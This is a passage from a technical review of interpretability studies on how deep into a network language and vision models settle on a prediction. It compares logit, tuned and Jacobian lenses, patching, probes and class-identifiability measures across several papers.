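*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also supports the objection. It examines steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to push the output towards a chosen answer. The tuned lens makes answers appear at earlier layers than the logit lens does. To see which reading is more useful, the paper compared the layer that each lens would pick with the one where steering worked best, out of all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The logit lens matched or nearly matched the best layer for four of five kinds of question, and the tuned lens for only one. On analogies, the tuned lens picked layer 21, where steering had just 8% of its effect at layer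 24. So even when the tuned lens can read an answer at some layer, steering at that layer may not change it. However, the test favours the logit lens, which, as the paper notes, measures exactly what steering uses.

The Jacobian lens offers another comparison because it corrects for drift without training on the final prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the method, applies it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model follows an instruction to count to five and introspect. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Words such as "halfway" and "thoughts" appear after that, and the predicted next token takes over only in the last few layers. Correcting for drift therefore doesn't by itself produce an early next-word prediction. The standard version of the lens also averages over effects on words further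 ahead, which may favour general concepts, but the researchers report that their qualitative results hold without those effects.

How much the choice of lens matters seems to depend on what one measures. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can help explain closed ones, swapped the logit lens for a tuned lens in a small exploratory check and found no significant impact on its results. *LatentLens* (2026) counted how many image tokens inside language models gave interpretable words. The tuned lens did better than the logit lens in one of four models, by 1.8 percentage points, and worse in the other three. This may be because the tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, which needn't be a meaningful word at an image token.

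Lioubashevski and colleagues object to the tuned lens for a different reason. They use the logit lens to study the order in which a model's first, second and third choices become fixed. They argue that the tuned lens may approximate the final top choice better, but that this could be a disadvantage because it might hide changes among the lower-ranked tokens. This is plausible because the training objective weights each word by its final probability. If "toy" ends up with 90% and "ball" with 3%, the lens can get "ball" quite wrong without adding much to its training loss. This hardly matters for questions about the top choice, but it could distort a study of the lower-ranked ones.

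### A late decision or a failed readout?

These explanations can be hard to tell apart, as the two speech models in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* show. Both have 28 layers and responded to the same spoken commands. The logit lens found the final prediction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni for 40% of the samples, but in Kimi-Audio it found the final prediction before layer 19 for none of them.

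The paper also reports results from linear probes trained to recognise what the speaker was asking for, and these are almost the same for the two models. Accuracy is low up to layer 6, jumps at layer 7 and starts to decline at layer 15. Kimi-Audio, like Qwen, evidently has the content of the command available by layer 7. But it could still choose its reply much later than Qwen, because understanding a command is only part of choosing the first word of a reply, and because the probes used an average over the audio tokens, while the lens was applied to the last position.

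The paper's retraining experiments don't settle whether Kimi-Audio chooses its replies only after layer 19. They trained the models to adapt their replies to the speaker, for example by telling a child to ask an adult for help. On a scale from −1 to 1, retraining layers 15 to 27 gave Qwen a score of 0.75 for adapting to age, but Kimi-Audio only 0.03. Retraining layers 0 to 14 gave both models scores above 0.9. If Kimi-Audio chose its replies only after layer 19, retraining the late layers should have had more effect. However, information about the speaker's voice fades after layer 6 in both models, so too little of it may have remained in Kimi-Audio's late layers for retraining to work.

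The sudden jump in Kimi-Audio's readout after layer 19 doesn't settle the matter either, since the hidden state could switch format at that point. If a tuned lens found the final prediction at layer 12, the zero scores would point to a problem with the logit lens, though the doubts about trained lenses would still apply. Patching would be a stronger test. If inserting the layer 12 state from one command into a run on another changed the reply to match the first command, layer 12 would already contain the information that determines the reply. The paper reports neither test, and it gives no baseline for Qwen's 40%, which could be inflated if many replies start with the same few words.

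The result may also depend on which token position is read. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, a later speech model with 48 layers. They played it a clip about the assassination of John F. Kennedy and asked which US city it took place in. At one of the audio tokens, "assassination" ranked first through much of the middle of the network. At the position where the model produces its answer, "Dallas" ranked first only in the late layers. Two positions can therefore give very different readings at the same depth, although this isn't a clean case of inference because the word "assassination" was partly in the model's own transcript of the clip.

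Relevant concepts were readable at only 4% to 30% of the audio positions, so Fan and colleagues took the best rank over all positions and a band of middle layers. Because this could turn up almost any word by luck, they also searched for ten unrelated words, such as "banana" and "guitar". These words appeared in 0.12% of the readouts, compared with 1% to 34% for the true answer's concept.

They also ran a patching test on clips that the model could answer only with sound. They silenced the audio, then restored the original hidden states at the audio tokens, one band of layers at a time. According to this test, the model uses information from the sound before the last fifth of its layers. In Kimi-Audio, the lens read only the last position, so useful information could likewise have been present at the audio tokens long before layer 19.

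## Pythia and Llama: which predictions settle early and which late

Even at the position that produces the next token, some predictions appear much earlier than others. Gupta and colleagues grouped predictions by type of word and by task in GPT-2 XL and three 32-layer models, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used the tuned lens to read predictions from the layers, so the doubts about that lens apply to most of their results, but not to the experiment in which they changed the hidden states directly.

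### Guesses from word frequency

For ordinary text, Gupta and colleagues used Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and they counted how often each token occurs in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up only about a quarter of the text but over 75% of Pythia-6.9B's top choices at the first layer. Later layers replace these guesses with more fitting words, a process the researchers call "guess-then-refine".

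The 75% mostly results from counting only top choices, rather than from a strong early preference for common words. Suppose a readout has no information about the context and gives every token its overall frequency. If "the" is the most common token, at 5% of the text, it ranks first at every position with a probability of only 5%. A readout with more information gives "the" a high probability in the few places where it fits and almost none elsewhere, but the average is still 5%. In Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's average probabilities at intermediate layers matched those of the final output. So the first layer doesn't assign too much probability to common words overall, but it lacks the information about where they belong.

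The "decision flip rate" is the percentage of a layer's top choices that differ from the final prediction, or 100% minus top-choice agreement. In Pythia, almost 80% of the first-layer guesses from the ten most common tokens changed by the last layer, as did nearly all guesses from outside the top hundred. Since the ten most common tokens make up 75% of first-layer guesses, only around 15% of all first-layer guesses match the final prediction.

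The 80% flip rate is for the first of 32 layers, so it isn't evidence against a near-final prediction at the halfway point. The paper plots the rate for the middle of the network but gives no number, and its text reports only that the rate drops with depth.

### Function words and facts

To compare parts of speech, Gupta and colleagues gave each model 100,000 passages per category. For each passage, they found the earliest layer at which the lens ranked the model's final prediction first, or within some looser cutoff. Punctuation, prepositions and determiners such as "the" appeared in the early to middle layers, while nouns, verbs and adjectives appeared much later.

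The frequency guesses could produce part of this ordering. A layer that ranks "the" first at most positions will match the final prediction whenever that prediction is "the", whether or not the ranking reflects any evidence for it. The researchers also recorded the last layer at which each prediction crossed the limit, which for first place is the saturation layer, and found qualitatively similar results. This measure accounts for words that lead early, drop back and return, but not for a default guess that stays in first place until the evidence for it arrives.

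Facts give a wider spread of depths. The researchers used prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", where the answer takes several tokens, and kept only correct answers. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the average layers at which the tokens emerged were:

| Token of the answer | Layer (of 32) | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | 0.84 |
| Second | 20 | 0.63 |
| Third | 12 | 0.38 |

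The last token is therefore available before the halfway point, while the first needs more than four fifths of the network. This makes sense if the answer is "New York City", because the model can predict "City" from "New York" without using the information about the statue. Gupta and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that the model may also have prepared the later tokens while computing the first.

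The three averages don't cover the same facts, though. For Pythia, the first-token average covers 409 prompts, the second-token average 846 and the third-token average 924, so some of the difference could come from which prompts each average includes.

The link between depth and difficulty is less clear when the model answers incorrectly. The researchers used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to mark where each incorrect fact ended. The third token still emerged at an earlier layer than the first in all four models. But multi-token answers needed more layers on average than single-token ones only when the model was right. Gupta and colleagues suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort, but they don't test this.

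### Multiple choice: the options before the answer

On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the readout changes in two steps. Gupta and colleagues tested four such tasks, including MMLU, a large set of exam questions with answers A to D, and a task of classifying text as positive or negative. Each prompt began with four worked examples. The valid answers usually rose to the top of the whole vocabulary within the first half of the network, but their order kept changing in the remaining layers. Pythia-6.9B was biased towards A in the middle layers on MMLU, and on the sentiment task it was biased towards "positive" on average up to the last layer.

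The patching experiment moves a hidden state from the sentiment task into an MMLU question, replacing only the state at the position that produces the answer. The result indicates that the two steps exist in the model and not only in the readout.

After an early swap, Pythia answered with a letter. The states at all other positions still belonged to the MMLU question, so later attention steps could fetch the options again. After a late swap, Pythia answered with a sentiment word. By then, the state at the answer position had fixed the set of possible answers, and the remaining layers didn't replace that set with the one the prompt called for.

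This doesn't show when the state fixes the answer, because a state can rule out every word except A, B, C and D without determining which of the four the model will give. One could test this by swapping states between two MMLU questions with different answers and finding the layer from which the model gives the inserted question's letter.

### A layer where the answer appears

*The Hard Decision Layer* makes a more definite claim about that remaining choice. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that a model commits to its answer at one identifiable layer, which is nearly the same for every set of questions. They applied the logit lens to four instruction-tuned models with two to eight billion parameters. For each question they followed the answer letter that eventually won, and averaged its rank among the options over all questions in a set. The hard decision layer is the one with the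 steepest improvement:

$$l_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_l\big[\overline{\text{rank}}_{l-1} - \overline{\text{rank}}_l\big]$$

(The paper prints the two ranks the other way round, which would pick the largest deterioration, but its text makes the intention clear.)

This definition gives a hard decision layer to every model whose average rank improves at all, because every falling curve has a steepest step. The claim that models settle on a prediction at that layer depends on how large the step is and how little changes afterwards.

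An average rank doesn't directly show how often the eventual answer was already in first place. But the paper also reports the standard deviation, and the two together nearly determine it. Let $m$ be the average rank, $s$ the standard deviation, and $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ the shares of questions on which the eventual answer ranked second, third and fourth. Then

$$p_2 + 2p_3 + 3p_4 = m - 1$$

$$p_2 + 4p_3 + 9p_4 = s^2 + (m-1)^2$$

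Since no share can be negative, the two equations limit the total to a small range. The table applies this to QASC, a set of science questions that require combining two or more facts.

| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank, layer before → at layer | Eventual answer already first | Accuracy at layer → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 (56%) | 2.35 → 1.42 | 63–65% | 59% → 74% |
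| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 (63%) | 1.86 → 1.32 | 78–83% | 56% → 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 (69%) | 2.31 → 1.04 | 96% | 70% → 72% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 2.41 → 1.56 | 62–70% | 51% → 67% |

(One of the paper's captions describes the first accuracy figure as an average over all layers from the hard decision layer onward, another as the value at the layer itself.)

Qwen fits the claim well. Its readouts before layer 25 are correct about as often as chance, and at layer 25 nearly every eventual answer becomes the top-ranked option. The other models change more after the layer at which they supposedly commit. In Llama and Granite, about a third of the eventual QASC answers still rank below another option at that layer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only 39–53% of Llama's answers have settled by that layer, by the same calculation.

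Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that the layers after this point can be removed without hurting multiple-choice performance. But by the paper's figures, removing those layers from Llama (14 of 32) would lower its accuracy on QASC from 74% to about 59%.

Even in Qwen, the model may select an answer before layer 25. In a QASC question, it has to find the right option and then convert it into a letter. If it found the option at layer 15 and the letter at layer 25, a readout limited to A, B, C and D would stay near chance until layer 25. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem: the middle layers might represent an option as "b" or "second". The result also changed when the labels were i, ii, iii and iv instead of A, B, C and D. Qwen's accuracy with these labels was 57% at layer 25, although its final accuracy was 77%. The questions were the same, so some of what happens around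 this layer must concern the labels.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

In Gupta's results, Pythia keeps switching letters until late in the network, while *The Hard Decision Layer* describes a sudden choice that mostly lasts. Much of this difference comes from how the papers average their results.

The switching in Pythia's averages doesn't establish that its answers to individual questions keep changing, because Gupta and colleagues average the rank of each letter over all questions. If a model settled every answer at layer 16, with each letter winning equally often, all four letters would have an average rank of 2.5 from that layer onward. Their curves would nearly overlap, and tiny fluctuations would make them cross. The curves would look much the same if the model hadn't settled anything. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal follow the eventual winner of each question, so the same model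 would produce a sharp drop at layer 16 in their analysis.

The average lead of "positive" in the sentiment task is better evidence of late change, provided that the final answers are more evenly divided. The models also differ, because Pythia-6.9B is a base model without instruction training. A model that can't answer a question may have no stable preference.

The two papers mostly agree on depth, and both place the choice among the options in the second half of the network. *The Hard Decision Layer* ranks only the four letters, so it can't show when they rise above the rest of the vocabulary and provides no evidence about the first half. For multiple-choice questions, the readout halfway through the network seems to show that the answer will be one of the letters, but not yet which one.

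Predictions on individual questions are less orderly than the averages suggest. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) followed 9,000 answers to MMLU questions through the layers of three instruction-tuned models, two of them the same Llama and Mistral versions as in *The Hard Decision Layer*. It tracked each answer's margin, how that margin changed from one layer to the next, and how far the answer was from being overtaken. The largest group of answers was correct but unstable across layers. An average rank that stays flat after layer 18 can hide such cases, because an answer to one question can lose the lead while an answer to another regains it.

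Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also looked briefly at free text, reading the layers at the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th generated token of Qwen's solutions to school-level maths problems. The top choice again stabilised around layer 25, although the pattern was weaker and the other candidates showed no clear order. If this holds more widely, the layer where the top choice stabilises may depend less on the multiple-choice format than on where Qwen's hidden states become readable.

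### Do harder problems use more layers?

The difference between "City" and the first word of an answer suggests that harder predictions need more depth. But parts of speech and answer positions differ in many ways besides difficulty. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues varied difficulty more directly in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), using short family stories. In an easy one, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model should complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Harder stories chain up to ten relationships, and every answer is a single token.

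Earlier work had found little sign that models reserve their later layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found that later layers contribute less, a result that also holds in Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. They saw no evidence that those layers combine intermediate results when a question takes several steps. Curth and colleagues object that such studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer. For Gupta's three-token facts, for example, an average over layers 27, 20 and 12 would hide a change in the first token alone.

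The tests covered models from GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, with 100 stories at each level of difficulty. In every model, the logit lens began to assign very high probability to family words about two thirds of the way through the network, earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. As with the letters in MMLU, this shows only that the kind of answer is settled, because any family word counts, including "uncle" when the correct answer is "daughter".

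In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories, but in Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and the seven-billion-parameter Qwen models, it began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories. The smaller models had poor accuracy overall, so they may have solved too few problems to show a difference. The larger models' results are consistent with longer chains taking more layers, but the logit lens can't rule out that their answers to hard stories merely became readable later.

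A patching experiment tested when the model uses each part of a story. Curth and colleagues changed one relationship, for example from "brother" to "uncle", so that the model's answer changed too. They then restored a single hidden state from the original story and measured how much of the original answer came back. If $D$ is the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, the recovery score is

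$$\text{Recovery} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

A score of 1 means that the restored state fully recovers the answer. Restoring the state at the changed word works in the early layers but stops working once other positions have received that word's information. Restoring the state at the last position works only after the information has arrived there.

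In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. Harder problems therefore changed how the models used their depth, partly by making them start sooner rather than finish later. In the simplest stories, which contained mostly brothers and sisters, the information also reached the last position earlier. That effect disappeared in stories with more varied relationships, so it may depend on the kind of story. Each setting used at most 30 stories.

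### What training changes

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories in two ways. One used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains small additions to them, here only in the attention steps. The other changed every weight.

After LoRA training, family words became readable at about the same depth as before, and the models solved easy and hard stories at similar depths. After full training, family words became readable much earlier, and accuracy rose at later layers for hard stories than for easy ones, especially in the larger models. But full training also destroyed the models' general ability to predict text. GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 14.2 to over 1,000 after full training, but only to 14.5 after LoRA. Only the LoRA versions could handle chains longer than those in training. The researchers suggest this may be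 because the fully trained models had learned to use all their layers for ten relationships, leaving none for an eleventh.

These results weaken a central argument of *The Hard Decision Layer*, that the decision layer is a property of the architecture. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal trained Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions per set and found the layer in the same place in seven of eight comparisons. But they used LoRA, which also left the depth of the readout almost unchanged in the family stories, while full training moved it. Their four models have similar architectures, yet the decision layers lie from 56% to 80% of the way through the network. Llama and Mistral both have 32 layers, but their decision layers are two layers apart. Training seems a more likely source of these differences than architecture.

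The paper also reports that its larger models settle on a prediction earlier. But it covers only four models, each from a different family, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effects of their other differences.

### Larger and reasoning-trained models

Training a model to reason in writing might also change how it uses its layers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares ordinary models with versions trained through the DeepSeek-R1 pipeline to write out long chains of reasoning. Measured with the logit lens, the probability of the answer is near chance in the early layers, rises through the middle and often jumps near the end. Reasoning training strengthened this late jump much more in models with 32 billion parameters than in those with seven billion. On this evidence, larger size and reasoning training don't move the answer towards the middle of the network.

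The paper also removed the direction that represents the answer token from the hidden states at four depths. In the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on a set of logic problems, and the effect clearly peaked in the late layers. This supports the view that the model uses this direction. The late peak is weaker evidence of when the answer forms, because the output head uses the same direction to score the answer. Removing it shortly before the head necessarily lowers the score, whereas after an earlier removal the remaining layers can restore the direction.

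*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) turns late settling into a measure of effort. For each token that a model writes, it compares every layer's distribution with the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. A token whose distribution comes close to the final one only in the last part of the network is a "deep-thinking token". If $c_t$ is the layer at which token $t$ settles, $L$ the number of layers and $\rho$ the relative depth at which the last part begins, then a text of $T$ tokens has a deep-thinking ratio of

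$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[c_t \ge \lceil \rho L\rceil\big]$$

The function words and nouns in Gupta's study fit the assumption that difficult tokens settle later. The smaller models in the family stories don't, because their accuracy rose at the same layer for two relationships as for ten. A high ratio could also mean that a text contains many nouns and few repeated phrases. (The "commitment boundary" that Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, identify in reasoning models is something else, the written step after which the answer no longer changes, rather than a layer.)

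How much the late layers seem to matter also depends on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers and measured how much performance fell. When the test only compared the probabilities of given answers, models could lose most layers with little effect, but not the first few. When models had to generate text, they needed the middle and deeper layers to reason and to stay coherent over longer passages. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how much the layers after the midpoint contribute.

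## Vision transformers: how the class prediction forms

An ImageNet classifier assigns each picture to one of 1,000 classes. The class token starts out identical for every picture, so any preference among the classes has to come from the layers. Vilas and colleagues tracked this preference through seven vision transformers by applying the output head after every layer to both the class token and the image tokens. A standard vision transformer applies the head only to the class token.

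### Class identifiability in seven models

They mostly used ImageNet-S, a selection of ImageNet photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects, and sampled five images per class. Their score, class identifiability, depends only on how highly the head ranks the correct class among all $|C|$ classes:

$$\text{Class identifiability} = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class} - 1}{|C|}$$

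The score is 1 when the correct class ranks first. A readout that ranks the classes at random scores about 0.5 on average, so 0.5 is effectively the minimum.

In all seven models, the average score rose with depth for class tokens and image tokens alike. It varied more among the image tokens. By the last layer, the head ranked the correct class first at between 52% and 90% of the image tokens, depending on the model:

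| Model | What sets it apart | Image tokens with the correct class first | Images with at least one such token | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 layers, patches of 32 × 32 pixels | 60.7% | 95.6% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 layers, patches of 16 × 16 pixels | 67.0% | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 layers | 72.6% | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| MIIL | Pre-training on cleaner labels | 78.5% | 95.5% | 86.3% |
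| Refinement | Extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.6% | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR100 | Fine-tuned on a set with 100 classes | 90.4% | – | – |
| GAP | Head reads the average of the image tokens | 52.1% | 98.5% | 84.1% |

The CIFAR100 figure isn't comparable with the others, because a random guess is right ten times as often with 100 classes as with 1,000.

The GAP model's image tokens have the lowest rate, even though the model has no class token and its prediction depends entirely on them. One possible reason is that only their average has to favour the correct class. If ten tokens each rank a different wrong class first and all rank the correct class second, their average can still rank the correct class first.

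Nearly every image has at least one token that ranks the correct class first, including most of the images that the network misclassifies. ViT-B/32 misclassifies about 18% of the images, but only 4.4% have no such token, so at least three quarters of the misclassified images have one. Vilas and colleagues infer that information about the correct class survives in misclassified images. The test is easy to pass, though, because an image has dozens of tokens and only one needs to rank the correct class first. A photograph labelled "toilet" may also contain a cat, in which case the network can predict "cat" while the patches showing the toilet rank "toilet" first.

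### An identifiability of 0.95 and an accuracy of 10%

A January 2026 blog post, *Lab Note*, repeated the class-token measurement on ViT-B/16 and broadly reproduced the rise. It also plotted accuracy, or how often the correct class ranked first. At layer 5 of 12, identifiability was about 0.95, but accuracy was about 10%.

Both numbers describe the same readouts. A correct class in 50th place among 1,000 scores

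$$1 - \frac{49}{1000} \approx 0.95$$

The same rank in GPT-2's vocabulary would score

$$1 - \frac{49}{50257} \approx 0.999$$

A correct answer ranked 50th is ahead of 95% of the options in the vision model and 99.9% in GPT-2. GPT-2 could reach an identifiability score of 0.95 by ranking the correct token around 2,500th, which is not a near-final prediction. Equal identifiability scores in a vision model and a language model therefore don't mean equal progress towards an answer.

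When the average score is 0.95, the typical rank of the correct class can be far from 50th. If the correct class ranks first for 10% of the images, tenth for 80% and 420th for the remaining 10%, the average score is 0.95 but the typical rank is 10. *Lab Note* infers from the average that the correct class is frequently in the top 5%, which is probably true, but the average alone doesn't establish it.

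ImageNet's classes make high scores even easier to reach, because about 120 of the 1,000 are dog breeds. A readout that ranked all the dog breeds first, in random order, would score about 0.94 on a picture of a dog but rank the correct breed first less than 1% of the time. A score of 0.95 could therefore come from a state that encodes only "some kind of dog."

At layer 5, shortly before the halfway point, ViT-B/16's top choice matches its final prediction for at most about a quarter of images. Neither identifiability nor accuracy measures this agreement directly, but the accuracy figures limit how high it can be. The network classifies about 86% of images correctly in the sample used by Vilas and colleagues. On those images, the layer 5 readout can match the final prediction only if it is also right, which happens for at most 10% of all images. Even if it also matched the final prediction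 on all of the 14% that the network gets wrong, the two would agree on only 24%. This limit is approximate because the samples differ.

A failed readout could explain part of this, as it did for GPT-Neo. *Lab Note* also reports results from linear probes trained separately on the class token at each layer. In the middle layers, these probes were much more accurate than the network's own head. The post concludes that the way the class token represents the label changes with depth. It separately tests whether the network uses this early information, by shuffling class tokens between images. A tuned lens would help here, and Joseph lists it among the open problems for vision models.

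Vilas and colleagues are more sceptical of probes. They trained one for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, with ten examples per class, and the probes were often more accurate than the head in the inner layers. But when the researchers removed image tokens in order of probe score, the scores didn't significantly predict which tokens the network needed. Their own ranking did better, and the network kept its accuracy with up to 60% of the least important tokens removed. The comparison wasn't quite even, because this ranking came from a gradient calculation that estimates how much each token could help the class token, while the probes only estimate how well a token reveals the class.

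### From the image tokens to the class token

Image tokens evidently build up class information by exchanging it among themselves, without help from the class token. When Vilas and colleagues blocked all attention between different image tokens in ViT-B/32, the share of image tokens whose top-ranked class was correct fell from 60.7% to 0.12%, about chance level. Blocking attention between the image tokens and the class token instead left the share unchanged. The comparison is uneven, because the first block removes nearly all of a token's sources and the second removes only one, but the second result doesn't depend on the first.

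Object tokens, such as the patches showing a zebra, rank the correct class highly at earlier layers than background tokens do. In deeper layers both kinds of token rank it highly, and at the last layer it ranks first at 72% of object tokens and 56% of background tokens. Deleting the background from the input lowered the rate for object tokens to 45%, and deleting the object lowered the rate for background tokens to 39%. The background tokens' 39% rate without the object suggests that the network has learned which surroundings go with which class.

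The class token has to collect all this through attention, and the timing of the feed-forward steps is consistent with that. Vilas and colleagues measured the share of tokens for which each step's output gave the correct class a higher logit than its input did. For attention, the share was above chance at some stages of every model and was generally higher for the class token. For the feed-forward steps, it peaked around the second-to-last layer and was below chance elsewhere.

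The peak comes in the second-to-last layer because its feed-forward step is the last one whose changes to the image tokens can still reach the class token. In the last layer, the feed-forward step comes after attention, too late for this to happen. In the GAP model, whose head uses the image tokens directly, the last layer's feed-forward step had the most influence on the readout, which supports this explanation.

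Feed-forward steps in earlier layers may help more than their below-chance values indicate. A step's output is added to the running sum, so an output with a logit of 2 raises the sum's logit from 5 to 7. If the comparison uses the output before this addition, as the formula in the paper suggests, the step counts as a failure because 2 is less than 5.

Vilas and colleagues also examined what the late feed-forward steps add to the hidden states. Each step's output is a sum of stored vectors, weighted according to the input, and the output head can be applied to these vectors just as it is to hidden states. One vector in layer 11 of ViT-B/32 most strongly promotes "racket", "tennis ball", "ping-pong ball", "volleyball" and "croquet ball", and another promotes three kinds of spider as well as "harvestman" and "spider web". In the second-to-last layer, the most active vectors promoted the correct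 class more often for images the network classified correctly than for those it misclassified (the GAP model was again the exception). So one layer before the end, the network is still making updates associated with correct classification.

### A cat that first reads as a dog

Joseph gives an example of such a late change. She applied the logit lens to a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet. The top class was a dog before layer 9 and changed to a cat before layer 10.

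She describes the readout before layer 9 as having picked up on "animal". ImageNet has no class for animals in general, so a state that represented only "animal" would have to read out as a particular species. The dog may therefore have been the nearest available label rather than an error that the network later corrected. Another plot in the post, which tracks how the layers contribute to the scores of "tabby", "collie" and "banana", fits this idea, because the two animals start to separate from the banana at the eighth layer.

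In another demonstration, Joseph changed the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie by patching the class token's part of one attention head in layer 11. The prediction could therefore still change at that depth, but it may already have been settled, since a strong enough change shortly before the output can overturn a settled answer.

These observations come from a few demonstration images. If the network predicts a coarse category before a specific one, that would explain how identifiability can reach 0.95 while accuracy is at 10%. Testing this properly would require grouping the classes into families and checking, over thousands of images, whether the prediction settles on a family before it settles on a class. As a related project, Joseph suggests investigating whether the network identifies some ImageNet classes earlier than others.

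### Blurred images and fine-tuning

Gao and colleagues tested whether training can make the correct class appear earlier. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 10,000 images with either blur or random noise, each at three levels of severity, and tested the resulting models on 1,000 new images. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on strongly blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Training on one type of distortion hardly helped with the other.

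The correct class also first took the lead at an earlier layer after fine-tuning, and the difference was larger for blur than for noise. The paper plots the average layer for each model but gives no layer numbers in its text, so the text doesn't show whether the correct class takes the lead before or after the halfway point. The probability of the correct class starts out about the same in all the models, then rises higher in the middle to late layers of those trained on the most severe damage. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved the later part of the computation rather than moved the answer to the first few layers.

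The average includes only images for which the correct class leads at some layer. The fine-tuned models get more images right, so their average probably covers a somewhat harder set. If predictions for harder images settle later, this works against the reported effect and makes it more credible. But the measure counts any lead, however brief, which weakens the evidence.

The same experiment shows that the identifiability score is insensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. With the strongest blur training, accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points, while the share of images with the correct class in the top ten rose by only five, from 90.3% to 95.4%. Much of the accuracy gain must therefore have come from images whose correct class was already in the top ten. Moving that class from fifth place to first corrects the prediction but adds only 0.004 to the identifiability score.

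### What the last layers still change

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, applied the final classification head to every layer of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with 12 layers. They trained it from scratch on ImageNet and, separately, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. If the prediction were nearly final by the middle, the head should work almost as well there as at the end.

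On ImageNet, the hidden states kept changing from layer to layer, while on CIFAR-10 the upper layers' states closely resembled one another. Even on CIFAR-10, though, accuracy on the training images rose until the last layer, so predictions can keep improving after the hidden states appear to have settled.

The researchers then let the ImageNet model stop at the first layer where its top class passed a set probability. Most images went to the last layer. This test is stricter than top-choice agreement, because a layer may rank the final choice first but give it too low a probability to stop.

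Jiang and colleagues also explain mathematically why predictions saturate. They assume that training makes the hidden state follow the shortest path, in a specific geometric sense, to its final position, so each layer brings the state closer in direction to its last-layer value. They also assume that the last-layer states of each class nearly coincide and line up with the head's row for that class, a pattern known as neural collapse. Under these assumptions, the probability of the correct class rises at every layer, and they infer that once the correct class ranks first, it stays first.

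A rising probability for the correct class isn't enough to support the inference, because that class could go from 40% to 42% while a rival goes from 35% to 50% and takes the lead. The researchers also acknowledge that real networks may not satisfy the shortest-path assumption exactly. The argument is a reasonable account of the general upward trend, but it doesn't rule out late reversals like the one from dog to cat.

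Much of the lateness seems to come from how people usually train these networks. Ordinary training judges only the last layer's output. Jiang and colleagues trained another version of DeiT-S in which the head's error at every layer counts:

$$\text{Loss} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{2l}{L(L+1)}\,\text{CE}(W h_l,\, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving that class a low probability. In a 12-layer network, the last layer counts twelve times as much as the first. On CIFAR-10, this version came close to its full training accuracy by about layer 7, while the ordinary one needed all 12. On ImageNet, the network could now stop early on most images, which made it 1.36 times as fast, but accuracy fell from 80.3% to 78.0%. A vision transformer can thus predict much earlier than it normally does, with some loss of accuracy, but ordinary training doesn't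 reward it for doing so.

*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) describes the late changes as the last of three phases, defined by how similar an image's tokens are to one another. Similarity drops in the first two layers, when the network adds vectors that mark each patch's position ("cliff"), stays near zero through the middle ("plateau") and rises again in the last three or four layers ("climb"). During the climb in ViT-B, images of the same class rather suddenly move closer together, and the states rather suddenly line up with the output head. The phase boundaries are loose. By the paper's own threshold, the plateau in ViT-B lasts all 12 layers of the network, which leaves no room for a climb.

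Similarity between tokens isn't a prediction, but Krishna Kumar also trained linear probes on the class token. At layer 8, they were right 60.4% of the time in the 12-layer ViT-B and 28.9% in the 24-layer ViT-L. ViT-L needed about 18 layers to reach a comparable stage, which the paper counts as ten layers of delay. In relative depth, though, the two are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.75, and both lie well past the middle. (With a different measure, ViT-L/16 has also served in work on the order in which a model's top choices saturate.)

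The evidence is more mixed when we compare which images a network treats as similar. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) measures how near each image's nearest neighbour at one layer remains at another. In a large vision transformer trained to classify images, the middle layers stayed similar to the later ones by this measure, which favours the idea that the network does much of its processing by the middle layers.

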